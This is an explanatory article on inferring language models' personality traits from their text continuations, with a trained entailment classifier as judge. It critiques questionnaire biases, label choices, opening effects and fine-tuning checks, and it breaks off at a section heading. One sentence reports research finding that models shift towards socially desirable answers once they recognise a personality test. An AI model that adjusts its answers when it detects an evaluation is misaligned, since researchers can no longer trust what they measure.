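# Measuring a language model's personality from the text it continues, with a trained classifier as judge

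## What it means to measure personality from a model's text

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Since about 2022, researchers have described these programs in terms psychologists use for people, such as outgoing, anxious, careful and agreeable. They mostly give the model a personality questionnaire and add up its answers. The alternative is to score text that the model writes. A researcher supplies the start of a text (the opening), the model carries on from there (the continuation), and a judge, either a second program or occasionally a person, rates the continuation for personality traits. The judge is usually a trained classifier, a program that its makers fitted to writing by people whose questionnaire results they already had.

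Suppose a researcher gives a model the opening "At the office party on Friday I", and the model continues "found a chair by the bookshelf and talked to one person all evening, which suited me fine." The judge scores this 1.9 for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher then asks the same model to rate the statement "I am the life of the party", and it answers 4, "slightly agree". The model now has a low extraversion score from its continuation and a high one from its self-rating. One example isn't enough evidence, so a real study would average over many openings and many continuations of each. If the gap remained, researchers would have to explain what each score measures.

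### Traits, types and questionnaire scores

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality along five scales. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, define them briefly. Extraversion is being outgoing and energetic. Agreeableness is kindness, trust and getting along with others. Conscientiousness is organisation, self-discipline and following rules. Openness is imagination and a willingness to try new things. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions; some researchers reverse this scale and report emotional stability instead.

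The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI, sorts people into 16 four-letter types, with one letter for each of four divisions: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, cites studies that found ChatGPT to be a fairly consistent ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging). Because each division has only two sides, a small change near the middle can flip a letter, while the same change would barely move a Big Five score.

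A Big Five questionnaire is a list of statements, each answered on a fixed scale, usually with five options from strong disagreement (1 point) to strong agreement (5 points). Each statement belongs to one trait and has a keying, which determines whether agreement counts towards the high or the low end of that trait. "Love to daydream" is positively keyed for openness, so the answer is used as it is. "Dislike changes" is negatively keyed, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. The questionnaire score for a trait is the average (or sum) over all of its statements.

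Keying can make a respondent who ignores the statements look unremarkable. Suppose the respondent gives the top answer every time. If a share *p* of a trait's statements has positive keying, the average score is 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. With half the statements keyed each way, the average is exactly 3, the middle of the scale.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote, so it continues a questionnaire with whatever would plausibly come next. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, and developers often use that training to give it a particular manner too. It understands the task better but may refuse. Wen and colleagues note that most chat models decline questions about personal opinions and experiences, which researchers get around by demanding only a number or rephrasing the statement.

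### Two precedents from human psychology

Psychologists inferred personality from completed sentences long before language models existed. *Sentence Completion Tests* (Holaday, Smith and Sherry, 2000) reviewed fifteen such tests. The most popular among the psychologists surveyed was Julian Rotter's Incomplete Sentences Blank, which has 40 sentence beginnings such as "I regret ...". A scorer marks each completion as showing conflict, as neutral or as positive, and uses the total to identify poorly adjusted students.

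Rotter's test illustrates two terms that are central to this subject, reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Two people scoring the same Rotter completions agreed with correlations between .44 and .91 (1 would be perfect agreement), and when students retook the test six months to three years later, their new scores correlated at only .38 to .54 with their first ones. Validity is how well a score reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Rotter scores correlated at .20 to .39 with clinicians' judgements of how disturbed the person was, so they gave some information about maladjustment, but not much. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a judge that measured extraversion by counting exclamation marks would give the same text the same score every time, even if the count had little to do with extraversion.

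Jane Loevinger's test uses 36 sentence beginnings, such as "When people are helpless…", the example given in *A growing concern for meaning*. Scorers assign each completion a stage, from impulsive to integrated, according to how complex a view of self and others it expresses. Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, describe the underlying assumption that each person has a core system for making sense of experience, which shows more in the structure of a sentence than in its topic. When they automated the scoring, two general-purpose language models with the full scoring manual in their prompts matched the expert's stage in 40 to 45% of cases, while a system fitted to expert-scored completions matched it in 86%.

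Both tests assume a single writer with an inner life to express. The traditional argument for them is that completions reveal needs and attitudes the writer could not or would not report when asked directly. Some evidence from people supports this. In *Reading Personality*, raters scored Rotter completions for extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism, and the psychoticism ratings tracked the originality of people's drawings and poems better than their own questionnaire answers did.

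The other precedent counts words instead of interpreting the text. Pennebaker and King (1999), in *Linguistic styles*, ran a word-counting program over diaries, student essays and journal abstracts. People's rates of using different kinds of words were fairly consistent from one piece of writing to the next. They also compared those rates with the Big Five self-reports of more than 1,200 students and found correlations, with what they called "modest effect sizes". According to P: The Online Newsletter for Personality Science, neurotic people typically use more negative emotion words and extraverted people more positive ones. The method assumes only that each person's word habits are stable and that differences in those habits track differences in traits, not that writing reveals hidden needs.

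*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) later showed how modest these effects are, pooling 31 samples with 85,724 people. The strongest correlation between a word category and people's self-reports was only .08 to .14, depending on the trait. All 52 categories together explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported personality, but 38.5% of the variation in personality as reported by others. Word use is apparently a much better guide to how a writer comes across than to how the writer fills in a questionnaire. A text-based judge and a questionnaire can therefore give different results for people as well as for models.

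*Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a recent study, combines the two traditions. It used 24 sentence beginnings only to get comparable samples of writing, ignored the test's own scoring system, and ran a word counter over the completions with the beginnings removed. The method for language models is more or less the same, with a model in place of the adolescent and a trained classifier in place of the word counter.

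### Why not just use the questionnaire?

The bluntest reason is that a model's answers can depend on how the page looks. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave about a thousand statements to five base models, all released between 2019 and 2022. They presented each statement with lettered options running from "Very Accurate" down to "Very Inaccurate", and again with the options in reverse. People answer the same way in either order, according to earlier studies that the authors cite. None of the five models did. Neuroticism shows it well:

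| Respondent | Neuroticism, original order | Neuroticism, reversed order | Most frequent answer, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL-1.5B | 3.46 | 2.97 | Very Accurate (74%) |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2.75 | 2.54 | Moderately Inaccurate (79%) |
| OPT-13B | 3.55 | 2.38 | Very Accurate (87%) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.60 | 2.38 | Very Accurate (99%) |
| OPT-30B | 2.67 | 3.31 | Moderately Inaccurate (93%) |
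| People | 2.80 | – | Moderately Accurate (29%) |

GPT-NeoX-20B gave the same answer to 98.89% of the statements (right-hand column), and the keying turned this into trait scores that could pass for a person's. Reversing the options put "Very Inaccurate" first, and the model's five trait scores then exactly matched those of a respondent who gives that answer to every statement. The model had very probably just kept choosing the letter A.

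When Song and colleagues removed the letters, the order no longer made a difference, but only because each model gave nearly the same answer every time. Four of the models answered "Very Accurate" to every statement, and GPT-NeoX-20B answered "Very Inaccurate" to 99.8% of them. The models preferred the same answers even when the statement was left blank, so their answers did not depend on the statements. When Song and colleagues corrected for this preference, the answers became more varied but depended on the order again.

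These were old base models with no training in following instructions, so the result does not carry over directly to current chat models, but weaker versions of the problem appear in newer models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small instruction-tuned models five personas each and varied the prompts without changing their meaning. These changes moved the answers by roughly half a point to a full point on the five-point scale. The wording of the task instruction and the choice of option symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E) usually mattered most, and for many statements such details accounted for more of the variation than the persona did. They did not test reversing the options, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

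Some models' profiles do hold steady when the test changes. *CAPE* (2025) found that shuffling the order of the questions shifted the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B but not those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. But a model that is stable under one change may not be under another. Wen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a Big Five questionnaire consistently across 2,500 settings, and Gupta and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's results changed with how the options were presented.

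A second worry is that the questionnaires and their scoring instructions are widely available online, and hence in the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. The models could nearly always match a statement to its trait, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.94 out of 1. That alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because anyone who understands English can guess that "life of the party" refers to extraversion. Filling in a blanked-out key word is a harder test, and GPT-5 recovered 79% of the words, against an average of 39%. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. These results don't prove that models adjust their scores unasked, but *The Personality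 Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models from several families moved towards socially desirable answers once they could infer that the questions were a personality test.

The third reason is independent of the other two. People use language models to write emails, stories and advice, and hardly ever to hear what a model thinks of itself, so what matters in practice is what that writing is like. Song and colleagues make the related point that a questionnaire calls for introspection, which a language model may not be capable of, whereas its training prepared it to react to text. They proposed giving models situations to react to and evaluating the reactions.

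When a second program scores generated text, its own biases affect the score. The same authors raised this problem when they criticised the earliest full procedure of this kind, by Karra and colleagues in 2022. The score also remains sensitive to wording, but to the wording of the opening rather than the questionnaire.

### What a score could be a score of

Suppose the judge works, the sample is large, and a model's continuations average 3.8 for agreeableness. Researchers disagree about what that number describes.

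On one reading, a personality score measures a lasting disposition of the model, which need not involve any inner life. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) defines disposition as regularities that are specific to a model and reappear when researchers repeat the same task. Song and colleagues likewise ask only whether there are consistent patterns of behaviour. The best argument for this reading is that developers now train such patterns into models on purpose. *Narrative Landscape* cites Anthropic's "character training", which aims to instil traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. If a company trains a model to have a trait and the trait then appears across unrelated tasks, it seems reasonable to say that the model has that tendency.

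Another view is that the score describes the training text. Caron and Srivastava found that the scores of GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, all lay within 26 percentile points of the human median, and suggested that the models had absorbed the mix of personalities in their data. This is weak evidence, because a fixed answering habit can easily produce middling scores. Experiments that change the training text are far more persuasive. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) compared versions of a model after further training on different kinds of text and found different trait scores. Wen and colleagues describe a similar result by Pan and Zeng for MBTI types, in which the thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving letters changed most. This view is hard to avoid for a base model, which has had no other training.

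The score may instead belong to a role that the opening sets up. A model trained on text from millions of characters can continue as any of them, and the opening indicates which one is speaking. Caron and Srivastava put single sentences such as "I am never the life of the party" before the questionnaire and found that scores moved in the expected direction, with correlations of .40 for BERT and .54 for GPT-2 (.25 and .40 after they corrected for simple copying). Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They had it hold conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, sometimes with an assigned personality trait, and had another language model judge its replies. Role accounted for 42% of the variation in openness scores, and the instruction to be open for 25%.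 Even with no trait assigned, the model scored higher on conscientiousness when selling electronics than when chatting. A defender of dispositions can reply that people also behave differently at work, and that a model still has a usual manner when nobody assigns it a part. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) accepts that there is a usual manner but treats it as a role, which it calls the "default persona".

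On the most skeptical reading, the judge has scored only style. Nagao and colleagues also told the model to write emotionally or rationally, and this alone changed how conscientious and agreeable it seemed. They call their results perceived personality, as opposed to "true" personality. The human evidence points the same way, since word counts explain other people's impressions of a writer much better than they explain the writer's self-report. With a person, one can at least argue that the style comes from their personality. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, leave open whether language models understand anything or are "advanced statistical imitators", and an imitator could pick up the warm phrasing of agreeable people without the conduct that usually goes with it.

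These readings overlap more than the dispute suggests. Training text can be the source of a disposition, and a default role that never varies is a disposition for most practical purposes. A researcher can distinguish the readings by changing one thing at a time. If only the openings change, scores should stay mostly the same if they reflect a disposition, but not if they reflect a role. Rewriting the continuations in a flat register, without changing what happens in them, will sharply lower a score that depended on style. The results may well differ by trait. In Nagao and colleagues' dialogues, the role had the most influence on openness, while for neuroticism the assigned trait accounted for 93% of the variation and the role hardly mattered.

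## The basic procedure: continuing questionnaire statements

The first full version of the method took its openings straight from a questionnaire. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *AI Personification*, wanted Big Five scores for four base models. Such models produce running text, so the authors could not count on them to pick an answer from a five-point scale. Their procedure, in a paper they revised in 2023, has five steps:

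1. Take the fifty statements of a standard Big Five questionnaire, ten per trait, such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I am full of ideas".
2. Give the model one statement as the opening, with no instructions, and let it write on. Repeat this 30 times per statement, because the model chooses its words partly at random and writes something different each time.
3. Pass each continuation to the judge, an entailment classifier, which returns a probability for each of the five traits.
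4. Convert each probability *p* to the questionnaire's scale as 1 + 4*p*, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 5.
5. Report the median score for each trait.

That comes to 1,500 continuations and 7,500 scores per model. The model receives each statement alone, so the order of the statements cannot affect the results, and there are no lettered options to introduce a bias toward particular letters. The scores also need no reverse-keying, because the judge scores each continuation directly, whether the statement describes a high or low level of the trait.

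### How an entailment classifier works

An entailment classifier takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Dana cancelled the party and stayed home with a book" implies "Dana was at home", rules out "Dana's party went ahead", and leaves "Dana is an introvert" open. One evening at home makes introversion a little more likely but doesn't imply it. Nearly all inferences about personality are like this, so a classifier that applied these definitions strictly would return "neutral" for most questions about personality.

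Karra and colleagues used a classifier trained on MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs labelled with these three categories, none of which concerns personality. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, had shown that such a model can still sort texts by other labels if each label is turned into a sentence and the model tests whether the text implies it. To decide whether an article belongs under sports, the model takes the article as the premise and "this text is about sports" as the hypothesis. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because nobody has to collect examples of sports articles first.

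The classifier can work very well. The documentation for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* gives an example with the sentence "one day I will see the world" and the labels travel, cooking and dancing. The model assigns travel a probability of 0.994. Karra and colleagues used a smaller, faster copy of this model.

Personality is much harder to classify than travel, and the evidence on abstract labels is discouraging. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI five times with different settings. All five versions scored between 90.0 and 90.8 on entailment, but their accuracy at sorting questions into ten topics ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. On emotions, which are closer to personality, all five did badly, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 18 out of 100. Two classifiers that are equally good at entailment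 could therefore produce different personality profiles from the same continuations.

Ma and colleagues also shuffled the words of each text. Accuracy on news topics rose by 2.7 points, and accuracy on positive versus negative film reviews fell by only 6.4 points. So the classifiers relied much more on which words occurred than on what the sentence meant. *UNMASK* (2026) found a related shortcut in two models trained on MultiNLI. The models were more likely to predict "entailment" when premise and hypothesis shared many words, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 11 to 15 percentage points. A judge that relies on such shortcuts would probably recognise introversion in a continuation that contains the word "introvert", but it might well miss it in one where somebody sits by the bookshelf and talks to one person all evening.

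Karra and colleagues had some reason to expect better. They built on a 2020 online notebook by Derek Mracek, who had run a zero-shot classifier on people's written answers to a self-report questionnaire. According to Karra and colleagues, Mracek found a strong positive correlation with the people's trait scores. That evidence comes from human writing, and from answers to questions about the traits being scored. Independent checks are still scarce. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of zero-shot classifiers with 22 datasets, covers sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, but not personality.

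### Three ways of posing the labels

The hypothesis was always "This response is characterized by", followed by a label. Karra and colleagues considered three ways of choosing the labels and turning the classifier's output into one number, and the choice among them matters.

For each pair of premise and hypothesis, the classifier produces three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two raw scores *a* and *b*, the probability of the first is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)), which equals 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)), so it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

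With **one label per trait**, the hypothesis names the trait, for example "extraversion", and the softmax compares entailment with contradiction. Karra and colleagues objected that a low probability is ambiguous. "I hate talking to people" should get a low probability for extraversion, but so may "The train leaves at nine", which has nothing to do with extraversion.

Another version gives each trait two labels, one for each end: agreeableness and antagonism, conscientiousness and disinhibition, extraversion and introversion, emotional stability and neuroticism, openness and closeness. The classifier computes a probability for each label separately, and a softmax combines the two. Karra and colleagues rejected this version because it still leaves out the neutral score. They do not mention that it also limits the range of scores. The inputs to the final softmax are probabilities, which differ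 by at most 1, so its output can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73. On the five-point scale, no text could score below 2.08 or above 3.92.

They chose the version in which the two labels compete. It puts the raw entailment scores for the two ends of the trait into a single softmax, so more probability for introversion means less for extraversion. According to *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a Hugging Face forum thread about the software that performs this step, this is the standard calculation when exactly one label should apply. In the thread, the software's author recommends it where possible because picking the best of several labels is much easier than judging whether one label applies on its own.

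Karra and colleagues argued that competing labels overcome the problem of unrelated text, but the labels do so only if such text happens to get equal entailment scores for both ends. Suppose a sentence about train times gets −3 for extraversion and −5 for introversion, which means that both are very unlikely according to the classifier. The difference of 2 gives extraversion a probability of 0.88 and the sentence a score of 4.52, the same as a text with raw scores of 5 and 3. This calculation doesn't use the neutral score either.

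Karra and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens. They also used the judge to score samples of the models' training data, including two collections of Wikipedia articles. Scores for all five traits tended to be above 3 in every collection, and extraversion was the most prominent trait in one of the Wikipedia collections. They interpreted this as "a positive sense of personality" in the data. But an encyclopedia article about a river is neither outgoing nor reserved, and a more likely explanation is that the classifier gives a higher score to the word "extraversion" than to "introversion" when the text contains no evidence of either. If so, a score of 3 isn't neutral. Scoring a few hundred sentences with no personality content would show the neutral score for each trait.

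The choice of label words can also distort the scores. "Closeness" was meant as the opposite of openness, but in ordinary English it means intimacy, so a continuation about confiding in an old friend could score lower on openness because it describes intimacy.

### Scoring one continuation by hand

In one published example, GPT-2 continued the opening "I don't talk a lot." with two sentences. In the first, the speaker is "more of an introvert" and not keen to take time to talk. In the second, the speaker wants control over their work and to "be able to talk a lot".

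The raw scores below are invented because Karra and colleagues published only the text, but the calculation follows their steps. If the classifier gives the first sentence −1 for extraversion and 2 for introversion, the probability of extraversion is 1 / (1 + exp(3)) = 0.047, and the score is 1 + 4 × 0.047 = 1.19, which is very introverted. If it gives the second sentence 0.5 for extraversion and 0 for introversion, the probability is 0.62 and the score is 3.49, which is slightly extraverted.

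What should the continuation as a whole score? Karra and colleagues tried three answers:

- **The whole response.** The classifier takes both sentences as one premise. If that gave −0.5 and 1, the score would be 1.73.
- **The first sentence only.** The score is 1.19.
- **The median sentence.** With two sentences, the median is the average of 1.19 and 3.49, or 2.34.

The same text can score as strongly or only mildly introverted, depending on how the researcher divides it. The first sentence stays closest to the opening. Later sentences can drift further from it, and here the second nearly reverses the first. The classifier also scores the continuation on the other four traits, although neither sentence has much to do with, for example, conscientiousness.

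The authors used the Wasserstein distance to compare the distributions of scores from the three options. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so a distance of 0.1 means a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. For GPT-3, Transformer-XL and XLNet, the choice of option made no difference because all of their continuations were single sentences. For GPT-2, whose continuations were often longer, the spread of the scores changed with the option.

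Length causes a bigger problem with whole documents. When Karra and colleagues gave the judge long documents from the training data, most scored close to 3. They explain that a long text can contain sentences that express opposite traits and many that express none, so they split the documents into sentences and short paragraphs before scoring them.

Another, more general reason entailment classifiers do poorly on long texts is that they learn from pairs of sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used them to check whether summaries of news articles were faithful to the originals. A classifier trained only on MultiNLI was 56.4% accurate when given the whole article and whole summary at once, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Splitting the article into two-sentence blocks and the summary into single sentences, then combining the results with a small trained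 component, raised accuracy to 73.5%. A classifier trained on an additional dataset improved less, from 72.1% to 74.7%.

Checking summaries is a different task from measuring personality, and the classifier's errors on it were not always towards middling scores. In one example, the classifier gave a 91% probability that an article supported a summary, although the article did not support the summary's last sentence. Researchers measuring personality should score each sentence separately and report how they combined the scores. They should also report the typical length of each model's continuations, because longer continuations may make a model look more moderate.

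### What the four models scored

All four were base models that other researchers released in 2019 and 2020, so the results are of historical interest. The table gives the median for each trait, with the reported uncertainty in brackets.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.97 (0.47) | 3.18 (0.39) | 3.07 (0.60) | 3.41 (0.73) | 3.15 (0.46) |
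| GPT-3 | 3.78 (1.06) | 3.66 (0.77) | 3.94 (1.10) | 4.19 (1.14) | 2.79 (1.11) |
| Transformer-XL | 4.02 (0.83) | 3.96 (0.78) | 3.43 (0.69) | 3.86 (0.66) | 3.36 (0.74) |
| XLNet | 3.55 (0.71) | 3.73 (0.64) | 3.63 (0.91) | 3.64 (0.87) | 3.01 (0.70) |

Karra and colleagues describe GPT-3 as the most generous, empathetic and extraverted of the four, and Transformer-XL as the most conscientious and emotionally stable. They attribute the differences to the models' training data.

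Differences in text length and sampling may explain some of the differences between the models' scores. GPT-2's scores all lie within half a point of 3, closer to the middle than any other model's, and it was the only model that wrote more than one sentence at a time. Longer texts tend to score closer to 3, so length may partly explain GPT-2's mild scores. GPT-3's scores vary the most. Its next word could come from its whole vocabulary, while the other three models were limited to the 40 most likely words at each step. That limit keeps out unusual words and could well make the continuations more alike. A comparison between models needs the same sampling settings and similar text lengths, and this one had neither.

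Most of the scores are above 3, like those of the Wikipedia articles. Without a corrected neutral point, or human continuations of the same statements scored by the same judge, nobody can tell whether an extraversion score of 3.63 is high.

### How much of the score comes from the opening

The questionnaire statement "I don't talk a lot" already describes an introvert. A model trained to continue text will usually stay on the subject and agree with the statement, because people who write such a sentence seldom contradict it in the next one. The four GPT-2 examples in the paper all begin this way. After "I am full of ideas", for instance, the continuation describes the speaker as "a very creative person". If this is typical, the classifier's scores will partly reflect the questionnaire's statements rather than the model's personality.

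The size of the effect depends on how many statements describe the high end of each trait. The website of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements, lists which end each of the fifty statements describes. Extraversion has five high and five low statements, but the other traits are unbalanced. Emotional stability has only two at the high end, such as "Am relaxed most of the time", and eight at the low end, such as "Get stressed out easily".

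Suppose a model has no tendencies of its own and only rephrases each statement, and a perfect judge gives every such continuation a 5 or a 1. The model's average for a trait is then 1 + 4*p*, the same as for a respondent who gives the top answer to every statement, so both scores contain the same error.

| Trait | Statements, high / low | Average over the trait's own ten | Average over all fifty |
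|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 / 5 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 6 / 4 | 3.4 | 3.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 / 4 | 3.4 | 3.08 |
| Emotional stability | 2 / 8 | 1.8 | 2.76 |
| Openness | 7 / 3 | 3.8 | 3.16 |

Karra and colleagues appear to have pooled the continuations of all fifty statements for every trait. The right-hand column shows the scores this would produce if continuations of the other forty statements scored 3. For emotional stability, that gives (10 × 1.8 + 40 × 3) / 50 = 2.76. Pooling greatly dilutes the effect, but a model with no personality still scores higher on openness than on emotional stability.

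This illustrates the effect the openings can have, but it does not explain the published scores, which are medians. In the idealised pooled case, every median would be exactly 3. Real continuations are also less clear-cut. Some openness statements are about vocabulary ("I use difficult words"), and a judge may detect no openness in their continuations. The published scores only partly fit the echoing explanation. Emotional stability is the lowest score for three of the four models, as expected, but GPT-2's lowest score is for openness, which should have been its highest.

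Karra and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the openings matter. They had GPT-2 write without any opening and compared the scores of its text with those of WebText, the collection of web pages it was trained on (they used the test portion, because OpenAI had not released the rest). The scores were nearly identical, with Wasserstein distances of 0.025 to 0.102 across the traits. When the same model continued the questionnaire statements instead, the distances were several times larger, at 0.139 to 0.630.

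The 2023 revision counts this in the method's favour, arguing that text written without an opening may not reflect a model's inherent traits and that the questionnaire brings those traits out. The argument has some merit. Much of what GPT-2 writes unprompted is news or product copy that shows little or no personality. An opening about parties at least gives the model an occasion to write something outgoing or shy.

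But we would expect this result if the statements themselves supplied the traits, as the added sentences did in Caron and Srivastava's experiment. The ranking of the traits also fits this explanation. Conscientiousness was the least prominent trait in all four collections of training text, but none of the four models scored lowest on it. Three scored lowest on emotional stability, the trait with the most low-end statements. This is suggestive at best, because the collections correspond only approximately to the models.

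A researcher could separate the two explanations with little extra work by reporting results for high-end and low-end statements separately. If "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background" both lead to moderately extraverted text, the model has a tendency of its own. If the first leads to text that scores 4.5 and the second to text that scores 1.5, the average mostly reflects how many statements of each kind are on the list. Balancing the list would correct the uneven mix, but the model would still echo the statements. *LMLPA* (2024), a later method, turned a questionnaire into open-ended questions and used an AI rater to score the answers. A question such as "What do you do at parties?" does not give the model an answer to repeat.

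### A check from fine-tuning

If the scores measure the traits they are named after, training a model on text by agreeable people should raise its agreeableness score and change its other scores less. Karra and colleagues ran an experiment that can test this, although their aim was to change GPT-2's personality. They used data from a 2019 competition in which people with known Big Five scores had written answers to questions about what they would do in various situations. For each trait, they fine-tuned (continued training) a copy of GPT-2 on the answers by people who scored above 4 on that trait. Then they repeated the original procedure.

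| Trait measured | Before | Agreeableness text | Conscientiousness text | Extraversion text | Emotional stability text | Openness text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.41 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.07 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.15 | 3.63 |
| Emotional stability | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.23 | 3.42 |
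| Openness | 2.97 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.47 |

The method does poorly at changing the intended trait. Training on text by agreeable people lowered agreeableness from 3.41 to 3.33, although the 2022 version of the paper lists agreeableness among the traits that improved. Text by open people raised extraversion to 3.63, while text by extraverts raised it only to 3.39, no more than text by conscientious people did. The authors noticed that training for one trait changed the others, and treated this as a control problem to solve later.

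The copy trained on openness text has the highest score of the five copies for every trait (tied for agreeableness). The copy trained on emotional stability text has the lowest score for every trait, including emotional stability. The five copies seem to differ mainly along one dimension, from generally high to generally low, although the method is supposed to measure five. The judge's five scores may all reflect something broad, such as how positive or fluent the text is.

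The training text may be at fault as well as the judge. Its labels came from people's trait scores, and word use is only weakly related to how people describe themselves, so the answers of agreeable people may not read as especially agreeable. Someone who scores above 4 on one trait may also score above 4 on others, in which case the five sets of training text would overlap. Every copy also learned to write like people explaining what they would do in a given situation, which might be why openness rose in all five, whichever trait each was trained for.

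A second experiment gives a rough idea of how far scores can move without a clear cause. Karra and colleagues trained GPT-2 to distinguish texts by high and low scorers, and then used it to write. Learning to tell extraverts from introverts gives a model no particular reason to write like either. The researchers drew the line between high and low extraversion at five different points, and the resulting extraversion scores were 2.89, 3.19, 3.24, 2.90 and 3.25, compared with 3.07 before. These scores span 0.36 and follow no visible order. In the first experiment, the change in the trait they were training for exceeded 0.36 only once, for openness, which rose by 0.50. Openness also rose by 0.45 in the copy trained on text by agreeable people.

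## Choosing what the model continues

Questionnaire statements make poor openings because models tend to echo them. Researchers have tried four main alternatives, all with the same trade-off. An opening that constrains the text more makes continuations easier to compare, but it also makes the score depend more on the opening and less on the model.

| Opening | Example | What varies between texts | What the opening adds to the score |
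|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence stem | "On my day off I usually" | The activity, company and mood the model picks | A subject, and sometimes a mood |
| First half of a human essay | A student's thoughts in the first week of college | How the model carries on another writer's thoughts | The writer's topic, style and personality |
| Situation or post to answer | "A colleague presented your idea as their own. What do you do?" | What the model does or advises | Pressure to behave in a certain way, often a role |
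| Almost no opening | "Actually," | Everything, including the genre | Very little |

### Sentence stems

A model can continue "On my day off I usually" with a party or with time alone, so the stem leaves open how extraverted the text will be. Few stems are completely neutral, though. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 97 newly written stems about relationships, personal growth, outlook on life and social pressure. Its example, "I feel that my father is always ...", assumes a father and somewhat invites a complaint about him.

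In each session of GenPT (generative projective testing), a model plays a character and finishes 20 of the stems, tells stories about 8 pictures, and describes 10 inkblots. The pictures and inkblots are also new, because models recognize the old ones. When the researchers showed Gemini a classic picture card, it named the card and gave the usual interpretation.

A second model, the interpreter, scores each finished stem from 0 (very positive) to 6 (severely conflicted), much as Rotter's scorers did. It uses other scales for the other tasks. The interpreter then follows new instructions to convert all the scores into a level from 1 to 5 for each Big Five trait. The stem scores measure how well adjusted the character is, so none corresponds directly to a trait like openness.

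The characters were 15 anime figures, and the "correct" levels came from a public fan database. The researchers also repeated the tests after telling the model it was in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how well those results agree with the neutral ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column counts exact matches with the fan labels, out of 75 (15 characters with five traits each).

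| Method | Agreement, job interview | Agreement, counselling | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.373 (28) |
| GenPT, Qwen3-8B as interpreter | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.333 (25) |
| GenPT, Intern-S1-mini as interpreter | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.293 (22) |
| GenPT, Phi-4-mini as interpreter | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.240 (18) |

The questionnaire did better on both measures, but it got only three more labels right than the best interpreter. Random guessing would get about 15 right. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the questionnaire's lead to the character descriptions, whose wording overlaps with the questionnaire's. All three interpreters scored the same texts, so the spread from 0.23 to 0.63 must come from the interpreters, not the openings.

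This is weak evidence about stems because the researchers never scored them without the pictures and inkblots. The fan labels are also a poor standard, since they record how viewers see a character.

A study with pictures gives an idea of how much a single opening can change a score. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had 15 models tell stories about seven pictures. They worded the instruction in three ways and repeated each combination three times, which gave 63 stories per model. Four models rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales. On the scale for emotional investment in relationships, the average was about 6 across all pictures but 4.60 for a silhouette against a bright window. People's stories about that picture also tend to score lower. Rewording the instruction had a detectable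 effect on only two of the eight scales, by less than a point. The choice of picture apparently affected the scores more than the wording of the instruction.

### A blank with five options

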